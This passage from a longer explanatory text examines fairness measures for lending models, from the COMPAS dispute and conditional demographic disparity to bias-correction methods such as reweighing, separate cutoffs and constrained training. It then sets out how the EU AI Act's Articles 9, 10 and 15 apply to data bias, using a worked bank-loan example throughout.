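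If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, the share of the group who would repay. Let *a* be the average score of those who would repay and *b* that of those who would default. Then *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so *b* = (1 − *a*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). For men, *p* = 0.8 and *b* = 4(1 − *a*). For women, *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 1.5(1 − *a*). If *a* and *b* are the same for both sexes, both equations can hold only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means the model must predict repayment perfectly.

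Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing the model with loan officers would not remove the conflict.

However, these results do not excuse every unequal outcome. The loan model fails every group measure described above, although failing all of them is not a mathematical necessity. A bank can cite the conflict between measures to explain why it met one and not another, but it still has to defend its choice.

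### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, an American tool that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) reports that COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10 based on more than 100 factors.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of black defendants as high-risk but only 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, because black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend about equally often. Flores and colleagues argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

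Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, the ratio of false alarms to correct alarms (*F*/*T* in the equation above, with reoffending in place of repayment) must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants if predictive parity holds. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a much higher cutoff than the one ProPublica chose, which some critics had blamed for the imbalance.

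She also calculated how the imbalance could affect penalties. Suppose judges gave the maximum penalty to everyone rated high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. The average difference in penalty between two groups would then be the gap between maximum and minimum, multiplied by the difference in how often the tool rates each group high-risk. If the maximum were two years longer than the minimum, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve about five months more on average than white defendants.

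Northpointe's reply did not resolve ProPublica's objection, because the reply concerned everyone the tool had rated high-risk, while the objection concerned people who had not reoffended. The base rates are also open to question, because they count a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

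### Conditional demographic disparity

European courts have mostly compared groups without asking whether each decision was correct. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) looked for a statistical measure that would fit this practice and found that courts had used two kinds of test, though not consistently.

Demographic disparity exists if the protected group's share of the people who lose out (*D*) is larger than its share of those who benefit (*A*). In the loan example, women make up 59.8% of refusals (196 of 328) and 30.4% of approvals (204 of 672), a disparity of 29.4 percentage points.

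The second test, called negative dominance, requires *D* > 50% > *A*. The loan model also fails it, but the paper rejects the test because it gives minorities too little protection. In the paper's example, a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, and a decision harms all 10 black employees. If it also harms 10 white employees, black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed, so the decision passes the test.

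Raw disparity can mislead too, as graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, show. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. When statisticians compared men and women within each department, the apparent bias against women disappeared. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with data from six departments, where women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. Averaging the departments' figures, weighted by each department's number of applicants, changes these shares to 42% and 40%.

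This second calculation compares *D* and *A* only among people who share some relevant attribute *R*, such as income or the department they applied to. There is a disparity where *D*ᴿ > *A*ᴿ. The underlying test comes from a 2013 paper by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders. Wachter and colleagues call this measure **conditional demographic disparity** and recommend it for discrimination cases.

They give several reasons why conditional demographic disparity fits the Court of Justice's reasoning. In Seymour-Smith, a British case about a rule that gave protection from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, the Court said the "best approach" was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the same proportions for women. The difference between the 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women who qualified was too small to establish discrimination. Conditional demographic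 disparity likewise considers both those who benefit and those who lose out. If a system has no conditional demographic disparity, its results are the same as if someone had divided applicants by the relevant attribute, ranked men and women separately within each division and accepted the same percentage of each. They think this procedure would clearly be lawful. The measure also gives the size of the disparity rather than a pass or fail, so judges can still decide how much is too much and which attributes are relevant.

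This measure does not perfectly fit the Court's approach. The Court compared rates within each sex, whereas *D* and *A* are women's shares of the refusals and approvals, which depend on how many women apply. If only 100 women had applied for the bank's loan and the model had approved 51 of them, the approval rates would still be 78% for men and 51% for women, but the disparity would fall from 29.4 to 17.2 points. The disparity therefore understates the harm to small groups, a problem close to the paper's objection to negative dominance. A court would do better to see the approval rates as well.

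### Income as a control or a proxy

The bank might argue that women get fewer loans because they earn less. Dividing the applicants into two income bands gives:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Women's share of refusals | Women's share of approvals | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 54 of 150 (36%) | 90 of 250 (36%) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 points |
| Higher income | 414 of 450 (92%) | 114 of 150 (76%) | 50.0% | 21.6% | 28.4 points |

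The average disparity, weighted by the size of each band, is 17.0 points, so income accounts for a little over two fifths of the original 29.4. The remaining disparity is in the higher-income band, where the model refuses 24% of women and only 8% of men. It approves lower-income men and women at the same rate. Income, at least when split into only two bands, does not explain the difference among higher-income applicants.

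It is harder to decide whether the bank should be allowed to control for income at all. Income affects whether someone can afford a loan, so few people would expect a lender to ignore it. But if women earn less because of unequal pay or unpaid care work, controlling for income hides part of their disadvantage, just as a narrow comparison group can in a legal claim. Grazioso and colleagues compare the choice of a control variable to the legal test of objective justification, and Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to the courts.

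Using too many controls can also hide a disparity. If a model does not use sex as an input, a man and a woman with exactly the same inputs get the same decision. A bank that controlled for every input would therefore always find a disparity of zero, even if one of those inputs were an almost perfect proxy for sex. The safest course is to report the disparity with and without each control, and to require the bank to explain why each control is relevant to repayment. For this loan model, the choice of controls matters less than usual because a large gap remains with or without them.

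### Decisions with more than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a bank offers small loans and standard loans. It refuses 20% of both men and women, but gives standard loans to 60% of men and only 20% of women. If an auditor counts both kinds of loan as "approved", the approval rate is 80% for each sex and demographic parity appears to hold. Comparing each outcome separately shows a 40-point gap in standard loans.

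Grazioso and colleagues tested how much this kind of simplification matters. They extended the usual measures to any number of outcomes and groups, and took the largest gap between any two groups for any outcome. They then compared this gap with the one an auditor would find after reducing the decision to one outcome against all the rest. They used two public datasets, one on American adults sorted into three classes by income and education, and one on students who had dropped out, had graduated or were still enrolled.

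In the data on adults, the full measure found a demographic parity gap of 0.32 between men and women. When the researchers trained a model only to separate people with low income and low education from everyone else, the gap appeared to be 0.02. Across the main tests, simplifying the decision understated gaps by up to 0.40 and occasionally overstated them, by up to 0.16 for differences in accuracy.

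Most of these results go in the expected direction, because the full measure of demographic parity takes the largest gap across all outcomes and so can never be smaller than the gap for one of those outcomes in the same predictions. The highest figure, 0.40, comes from dividing the students by both sex and international status. International men made up only 0.68% of the students, so a handful of predictions can change the result considerably. Still, an auditor who merges outcomes may hide a disparity by merging the ones between which the groups differ.

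Grazioso and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds even when base rates differ between groups. This could happen if two groups differed only in how many people belonged to each of two outcome classes, and the model treated those two classes identically. Grazioso and colleagues expect such cases to be extremely rare in practice.

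### Small intersecting groups

Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and disability status (yes or no) give 80 combinations. If 1,000 people apply, each combination has an average of 12.5 applicants. Suppose ten applicants are women over 60 from one ethnic minority, and the model approves five of them. The 95% confidence interval for their approval rate runs from about 19% to 81%. This range includes the men's rate of 78%, so these data cannot show whether the model disadvantages such women. The 27-point gap between all 400 women and the men has a margin of error of only about six points.

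*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of Ferrara's thesis, proposes choosing a statistical test according to group size. For large groups it uses a Wald test, which compares the observed gap with the variation expected by chance. For small groups it uses a Bayesian method that simulates many possible underlying rates and gives a range of plausible gaps. Ferrara also calculates the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size. An auditor who finds no bias in a group of ten can use this figure to check whether the audit could have found any.

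Testing every combination also produces false alarms. With 80 groups and a 5% error rate, an auditor should expect about four even if the model is perfectly fair. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend testing a group on its own only if there was reason to suspect bias before anyone looked at the data, and otherwise combining the results. Kearns and colleagues, as described by Grazioso and colleagues, check all the combinations but weight each gap by the size of the group. This makes chance findings less of a problem, but severe discrimination against a very small group then counts for little.

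Very large datasets have the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Wachter and colleagues therefore prefer to give courts the size of a disparity, whereas Ferrara favours significance tests. A bank can do both by reporting each gap with its margin of error. For the smallest groups, the margin will often be so wide that the bank has to collect more data or examine individual decisions.

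## How bias-correction methods work

A bank that has measured a gap can try to reduce it by adjusting the training data (pre-processing), the training process (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing). The methods described below all need applicants' sex at some stage, even though they aim to stop sex from affecting the decision. Many developers first try the simpler remedy of deleting sex from the data.

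### Deleting the protected characteristic

Deleting the protected attribute, which Hardt and colleagues call "fairness through unawareness", fails when strong proxies for it remain in the data. For example, researchers use US census income data to test whether a model can predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One input is a person's family role, with values such as "husband" and "wife", which indicate the person's sex even if the sex column is deleted.

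Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained the same type of model on four datasets, with and without the protected characteristic. The table gives the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points:

| Dataset | With the characteristic | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| US census income | 16.5 | 16.7 |
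| US communities and crime | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Dutch census | 34.9 | 17.9 |

Deletion halved the gap in the Dutch data but made almost no difference in the US census data. A developer has to test the model to know which will happen, and the test requires data on the characteristic.

One way to see the risk in advance is to train a second model to predict the characteristic from the other inputs. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this for several datasets in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that the second model correctly ranks two people from different groups, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the US census income data, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in a dataset on employment.

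The developer could also delete the strongest proxies. Kamiran and Calders found that this reduced the gap further but lowered accuracy, because the deleted inputs helped predict the outcome. A bank that removed income, job type and working hours from its loan model would have little information left for its predictions.

### Reweighing the training data

Kamiran and Calders's **reweighing** keeps every record but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight of a record depends on the person's group and on the label, which is the recorded outcome:

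weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated. The bottom is the actual share. Suppose the bank's training data contain 1,000 past borrowers with the same repayment figures as the applicants in the loan example. Of these borrowers, 40% are women, 72% repaid, and 24% are women who repaid. Each woman who repaid gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.72 / 0.24 = 1.2.

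| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 480 | 0.9 | 432 |
| Men who defaulted | 120 | 1.4 | 168 |
| Women who repaid | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| Women who defaulted | 160 | 0.7 | 112 |

In the weighted data, 72% of men and 72% of women repaid. The bank then trains its model as usual, except that a wrong prediction for a woman who repaid counts as 1.2 errors and one for a woman who defaulted counts as 0.7. The bank needs to know the sex of past borrowers to calculate the weights, but it doesn't need to know the sex of new applicants.

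For training programs that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until the groups reach the same proportions. The version that worked best duplicates and drops the borderline cases first. With one type of model, it cut the gap in the US census income data from 16.5 to 3.3 points and reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. They also tested changing the labels, which in the loan example would mean marking 48 women who defaulted as having repaid and 48 men who repaid as having defaulted. Such changes make more sense in hiring, where the label may be a biased manager's decision, than in lending, where they would falsify repayment records.

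Reweighing often leaves part of the gap because it equalises only the repayment rate. If women in the weighted data still have lower incomes than men, a model that relies on income will still approve women less often. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) tested reweighing on four public datasets and found that it often left a substantial disparity.

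A more basic problem is that reweighing aims at demographic parity even when the difference in the records is real. If 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants would repay, training data that put both at 72% lead the model to underestimate men's repayment rate and overestimate women's. Kamiran and Calders calculated how much accuracy an otherwise perfect model would lose by meeting parity. In the loan example, the bank would have to approve 80 women who would default, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 92%. If it could not increase the total number of loans, it would have to approve 48 women who would default and refuse 48 men who would repay, lowering accuracy to 90.4%.

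Bias correction can also harm the group that the developer wanted to protect. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which a model had to identify people with a medical condition. In one scenario, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighing raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed by six percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

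The simulated records were correct by design. If doctors had missed many cases in the minority group, the group's recorded rate would have been too low, and reweighing might have corrected part of the error. Whether to reweigh therefore depends on why the groups' records differ, which cannot be determined from the weights.

Other ways of choosing weights may work better than calculating them from the data alone. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and Wong, 2025) uses a program that tries many sets of weights and keeps adapting the ones that produce the best models. On eleven public datasets, these weights often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than calculated weights, particularly when the aim was demographic parity.

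### More data and better labels

Developers often respond to bias by collecting more data on the disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues tested how much the amount of data matters by removing people from the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. In the US census income data, the ordinary model correctly classified high-income men 8 percentage points more often than high-income women, an equal opportunity gap of 0.08. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised the gap only to 0.09, while removing all of them raised it to 0.21.

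Wrong labels did far more damage. Relabelling just 20% of the high-income women in the training data as low-income also raised the gap to 0.21, and relabelling all of them raised it to 0.55. The effect was much smaller in datasets with weak proxies for group membership, probably because a model cannot easily learn to predict worse outcomes for a group it cannot identify. On several datasets with slightly biased labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data produced a smaller gap than including it.

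These results come mostly from simple models and tables of personal data, and removing a group did have an effect in a set of chest X-rays. Small samples can also still be a problem, because a bank needs data on enough women to test its model. But more records of the same kind would not help a bank whose records are wrong. If the bank had logged late payments as defaults more often for women than for men, correcting those entries would remove the cause of the bias, while reweighing would only offset it.

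### Separate cutoffs

The method that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 gives each group its own cutoff and leaves the data and the model unchanged. Kamiran and Calders had already studied this idea and found that it balanced accuracy and parity better than changing decisions at random. They did not adopt it because it uses the protected characteristic in every decision, which could expose the user to accusations of reverse discrimination.

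To set the cutoffs, the bank needs a sample of people whose score, sex and repayment record it knows. For each possible cutoff, it calculates what share of the good borrowers and what share of the bad borrowers in each group it would approve. To satisfy equal opportunity, it picks a target, such as approving 90% of good borrowers, and finds the cutoff in each group that meets it. It then tries other targets and keeps the most profitable one.

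In the loan example, suppose that 60 women have scores just below the cutoff and that 36 of them would repay. If the bank lowers the cutoff for women to include them, the approval rate rises to 90% for women who would repay and 30% for women who would default. These rates match the men's, so the model satisfies equalised odds. The bank makes 36 more loans that are repaid and 24 more that default.

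Using the score to approve more women costs the bank much less than choosing them at random. The bank currently refuses 196 women, of whom 60 would repay. A lottery would have to approve 60% of them to gain 36 good loans, and would add about 82 defaults. If the bank earns one euro on a repaid loan and loses four on a default, separate cutoffs would reduce its profit by 16%, while the lottery would reduce it by 78%.

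In practice, the bank would have to estimate how many of the 60 would repay, or lend to some of them as an experiment.

The example is also unusually simple, because a single new cutoff equalises both error rates. If the band held only 44 women, 36 who would repay and eight who would default, the bank would approve 90% of the women who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Its decisions would then be more accurate for women than for men, and it could match the men's 90% and 30% only by making its decisions on women less accurate. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting two cutoffs for the same group. Applicants above the higher cutoff get a loan, those below the lower one don't, and those in between are approved or rejected at random. Equalised odds therefore limits the accuracy for every group to what the score achieves for the group it predicts worst. Equal opportunity doesn't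 require random decisions.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the costs with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, and compared its profit with the maximum it could earn if it set each racial group's cutoff purely for profit:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
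| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When everyone faced the same cutoff, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Equal opportunity removed this difference but reduced profit by about 7%. The percentages are only illustrative, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts. At a commonly used cutoff, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but only about 2% of new loans failed.

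Separate cutoffs for men and women don't require data on sex to train the model, so a bank can apply them to a model it has bought. But the bank needs data on sex to set the cutoffs, and it must know the sex of every applicant it scores. Hardt and colleagues recommend the method only when a company can no longer improve its inputs or collect more data.

### Training under a fairness constraint

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to avoid having to know each applicant's sex at the time of the decision. Their method looks for the most accurate model among those that keep the gap within a limit. For demographic parity in the loan example, the problem is:

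minimise the error rate, subject to |approval rate of each group − overall approval rate| ≤ *ε*

An ordinary training program cannot deal with such a limit directly, so the method turns it into a penalty. Let *Q* be the model, and let *v*ₖ be the amount by which a group's approval rate lies above or below the overall rate. With two groups and two directions, there are four such amounts. Each has a multiplier *λ*ₖ, which sets the price of exceeding the limit:

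*L*(*Q*, *λ*) = error(*Q*) + Σ *λ*ₖ(*v*ₖ − *ε*)

Two parts of the software then play against each other. The learner chooses a model that makes *L* small, and the auditor chooses multipliers that make *L* large:

1. The auditor starts with equal multipliers. The penalties for approving too many and too few people cancel out, so the learner trains an ordinary model.
2. The auditor measures this model's approval rates and raises the multipliers for the limits it breaks.
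3. The new multipliers make it cheaper to approve women and more expensive to approve men. The learner trains a new model with these costs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither side could improve its result by more than a small, preset amount.

Suppose each wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, and the multipliers subtract 0.15 from the total penalty for each woman approved and add 0.10 for each man approved, whether or not they repay. Without these adjustments, the learner would approve anyone whose probability of repaying is above 50%. With them, it approves women above 42.5% and men above 55%. If the model can use sex as an input, the method works much like setting separate cutoffs. If it cannot, it has to narrow the gap through proxies, for example by counting part-time work less heavily against applicants, which also helps men who work part-time and does nothing for women who work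 full-time.

The method produces a collection of models, and the software picks one at random for each application. Two applicants with identical data can therefore get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries many fixed combinations of penalties and returns a single model. This version becomes impractical with more than two groups because the number of combinations grows too quickly.

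*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on correction methods, explains that the gap between two groups can be twice the limit *ε*, because one group can be above the average and the other below it. If *ε* is 2 percentage points, men's and women's approval rates could be 4 points apart. The limit holds less exactly for new applicants than for the training data, and the margin of error is larger for small groups.

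The method can enforce equalised odds in the same way, but not predictive parity, because predictive parity compares the people the model approves, and that group changes with every new model. The method was designed for yes-or-no decisions and is normally used with one fairness measure at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to decisions with more than two outcomes.

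**Adversarial training** is another way to correct bias during training. The developer trains a second model to infer each person's sex from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever those inferences are accurate. The developer sets the strength of the penalty. Like constrained training, this method needs data on people's sex during training but not when the system is in use.

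The penalty can be hard to set. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested adversarial training on models that predict students' performance. At weak settings, the difference between male and female students changed only by random variation. At the strongest setting, one model's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. The difference between the sexes nearly disappeared, but the model became so erratic that the improvement was not statistically significant.

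### Which method costs least accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues compared constrained training with reweighing, relabelling and separate cutoffs. Most methods greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy. Separate cutoffs nearly eliminated the gaps but sometimes caused more errors than constrained training. The main practical advantage of constrained training is that the model can be used without the protected characteristic, but the comparison did not test this because every model received the characteristic as an input.

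Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that many such comparisons were unfair to separate cutoffs. Researchers had often required separate cutoffs to close a gap completely while allowing other methods to leave some of it. They had also compared methods that started from models of different quality, so a method could look better simply because its model was more accurate.

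To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models for 11 tasks on six datasets, mostly from US census surveys with up to 2.3 million records. They first removed each model's fairness correction by choosing the cutoffs that made it most accurate. They then took the most accurate model for each task, gave it separate cutoffs for each group, and varied the gap in equalised odds they allowed. At every gap size, this model matched or beat all the others within the margin of error. Constrained training also took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

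This is strong evidence for separate cutoffs, and it agrees with an earlier proof by Hardt and colleagues that separate cutoffs are close to optimal if the underlying score is close to the best possible. But Hardt is also one of the method's inventors, and the experiments left out reweighing and adversarial training, measured only equalised odds, and used tables of data rather than images or text. Organisations also can't use separate cutoffs if they cannot use the protected characteristic in individual decisions.

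Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, examined who gains and who loses when eight bias-correction methods are applied to 44 tasks from five datasets. The methods included reweighing, adversarial training and a post-processing method for equalised odds. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose substantially in 38% to 84% of tasks, and the advantaged group's rate fell substantially in 31% to 63%. One group's gains usually came with the other's losses. Earlier studies of image and text models had instead found levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone.

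Chen and colleagues then applied the best existing method only to the disadvantaged group and left decisions about the other group unchanged. The disadvantaged group still gained, overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone, and the total share of favourable decisions rose by only about one percentage point. This approach requires data on each person's group while the system is in use, because the software corrects decisions for only one group.

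Some of these results rest on weak data. One of the five datasets, the German credit data, has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975. Cruz and Hardt left it out because errors in its coding make it impossible to recover people's sex, yet sex was one of the characteristics Chen and colleagues examined in it. Cruz and Hardt also excluded the COMPAS data, which Chen and colleagues used, because of serious problems in how the data were collected.

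### Whether a correction lasts

A bank corrects its model for bias using past data, then applies it to new applicants, who may differ from past ones. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when the share of good borrowers in a group changes, but the good borrowers and the bad borrowers each look the same as before. It proves that a model that satisfied equalised odds on the past data still satisfies it exactly on the new applicants, while other fairness measures can change.

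After the bank lowers the cutoff for women, the loan model approves 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default, among both men and women. If a recession reduced women's base rate of repayment from 60% to 50%, these two approval rates would stay the same. But the share of women approved would fall from 66% to 60%, and the share of approved women who repay would fall from 82% to 75%. A bank that had aimed for demographic parity would have to adjust its cutoffs again. Equalised odds would also fail if the recession changed which kinds of people default, for example because borrowers with previously secure jobs lost them.

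Some newer methods return a model only if they can establish that it will stay within the limit when the population changes, so the developer may end up without a model. In the experiments in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), one such method, Shifty, found no acceptable model in up to five of ten runs at some settings.

A similar problem arises when an organisation protects privacy by training on synthetic data, which imitate the real data with some random noise added. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared the three kinds of correction on such data. Post-processing gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, while pre-processing and in-processing were more easily disrupted by differences between synthetic and real data. This result held even when the post-processing was set using synthetic data, so it did not depend on access to real records at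 that stage.

### Effects on other groups

Correcting a model's bias on one characteristic can worsen its bias on another. Suppose the bank can't increase its total lending. To approve 60 more women, it raises the cutoff for men and refuses 60 men it would have approved before. If many of these men belong to an ethnic minority, the bank has narrowed the approval gap between men and women but widened the gap between that minority and other applicants.

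Chen and Sarro (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, found that correcting bias on one characteristic often reduces fairness on others. They tested 11 methods, and fairness on the ignored characteristics got worse in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) repeated this kind of test with newer methods. Its own method had the smallest harmful effect on the ignored characteristic, but did not eliminate the harm.

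A developer can correct for several characteristics at once. Chen and Sarro found that this reduced overall accuracy only slightly more than correcting for one, but the effect on the F1 score, which reflects both missed positive cases and false alarms, was about twice as large with two characteristics as with one. The developer needs data on every characteristic it corrects for and on any others it wants to check for side effects.

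## What the Act came to require on data and bias, 2021 to 2024

EU equality law gives a bank a reason to correct a biased loan model, because the bank may later have to defend the model in court. The AI Act also requires the model's provider to look for bias in its data, act on what it finds and document the work before the first applicant gets a score.

### From the proposal to the final text

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 would have required providers to examine their data "in view of possible biases", but it did not explain which biases mattered. Apart from a rule on feedback loops, it contained no express duty to correct them.

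Both of the EU's legislators changed this. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its version, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), in December 2022. Parliament passed its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Parliament (2024) later published the amendments in the Official Journal beside the Commission's wording. Negotiators merged the versions into the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), dated 13 June 2024.

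| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify (Article 9) | known and foreseeable risks of any kind | risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | also equal access, democracy, the rule of law and the environment | risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Biases to look for (Article 10) | "possible biases" | those likely to affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination | also those that harm fundamental rights | same as Parliament |
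| Acting on bias in data | no express duty | no express duty | detect, prevent and mitigate | detect, prevent and mitigate |
| Quality of data | representative, free of errors and complete | representative; otherwise "to the best extent possible" | sufficiently representative and vetted for errors, "including the labels" | sufficiently representative; otherwise "to the best extent possible" |

The Council added fundamental rights to Article 9, which Meding takes as a sign that the legislators meant to cover discrimination. It also narrowed the range of biases that providers would have to look for. The Commission's phrase "possible biases" could have included any statistical imbalance, however harmless, while the later versions cover only biases likely to cause certain harms. A provider therefore needs some understanding of equality law to decide which imbalances matter.

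The duty to act on bias came from Parliament. In the final Act it is Article 10(2)(g), and it applies to biases the provider has identified under Article 10(2)(f). The wording is slightly circular, because the provider's duties include detecting biases it has already identified.

The final Act omits Parliament's explicit reference to labels. Article 10(3) probably still covers them, since they are part of the training data, and Article 10(2)(c) mentions labelling. But the explicit reference would have pointed providers to the fault that did the most damage in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. The 2026 amendment removed only paragraph 5, on the use of sensitive data. Paragraphs 2 to 4 are unchanged in the consolidated text in *Article 10*.

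### Risk management

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence of compliance into controls, which concern how an organisation works and what it documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. A bank that builds its own loan model is the model's provider and needs both, starting with the risk file under Article 9.

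The bank must list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them and take measures against them. It must continue to do this for as long as the model is in use. One such risk would be that the model refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

Article 9(8) requires the model to be tested against metrics and thresholds that the bank has set beforehand. Suppose the bank allows approval rates among people who would repay to differ by at most five percentage points between men and women. A model that approves 90% of such men and 75% of such women fails. The bank must then reduce the risk through the model's design as far as technically feasible.

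Setting the threshold before testing makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results. But the Act sets no limit on how large a gap may be. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and in practice the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, a limit the Council introduced. If loan officers overrule the model more readily for men than for women, the bank may find nothing to correct in the model, though it can warn the officers in the instructions. A bank may combine its work under Article 9 with the risk management that banking law already requires.

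### Examining the data for bias

Article 10(2) lists eight matters that a provider's data management must cover. The bank's file on its training data might contain entries like these:

| Article 10(2) | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| (b) Origin of the data | Records of 1,000 past borrowers, which the bank collected to manage their loans |
| (d) Assumptions | No default within two years counts as "repaid" and stands for creditworthiness |
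| (f) Possible biases | 80% of the men and 60% of the women repaid; loan officers used to turn away many women |
| (g) Measures | Staff corrected late payments that someone had logged as defaults; developers tested reweighing |
| (h) Gaps | No repayment history for applicants whom the bank refused |

The difference between 80% and 60% under (f) may be real, or staff may have recorded women's late payments more strictly. The bank has to find out which before it chooses a measure under (g), because reweighing distorts the model's predictions if the records are correct.

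The bank also has to decide when a bias is serious enough to matter. Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* that the Act has no clear standard of its own for when unequal treatment is unlawful. It relies on equality law, which courts apply to individual cases after the harm has happened, but a developer needs an answer before the model is finished.

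### Representative data and the place of use

Article 10(3) requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Several datasets can meet these requirements in combination.

For the loan model, the bank would compare its training data with the people it expects to apply, by sex, age, region and type of work. It should use expected applicants rather than existing borrowers, because the model will also score people the bank would previously have refused.

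The Act does not specify how many records of each group are enough. If women were 5% of applicants, a proportionate test set of 1,000 people would contain 50 women, and an approval rate of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Because the Act refers to statistical properties, the bank has a good argument for including more women in the test data than their share of applicants.

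Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, to the extent that its purpose requires. This matters most for models sold in several countries. If a vendor trained a credit model on German borrowers and wants to sell it in Portugal, it should test the model on Portuguese records and compare the error rates for each group, because part-time work or a short credit history may predict default differently there.

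### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. That includes a loan model that updates itself every month from new repayment records, but probably not one that stays fixed until the bank trains a replacement. But Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to pay particular attention to data that earlier outputs have influenced, so the bank would have to examine the replacement's training data for the same problem.

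Before launching a self-updating model, the bank could simulate several rounds of lending and retraining and record the approval rate for women after each one. The rate may fall because the model never learns which of the refused women would have repaid. One remedy is to lend to a few refused women at random to see who repays. In the loan example, lending to 5% of the 196 refused women would mean about ten loans, of which about seven would default.

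### Recording discriminatory impacts

A provider must write the technical documentation before it puts a system on the market, and Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. Point 2(g) requires the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Annex IV also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy for specific groups and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate.

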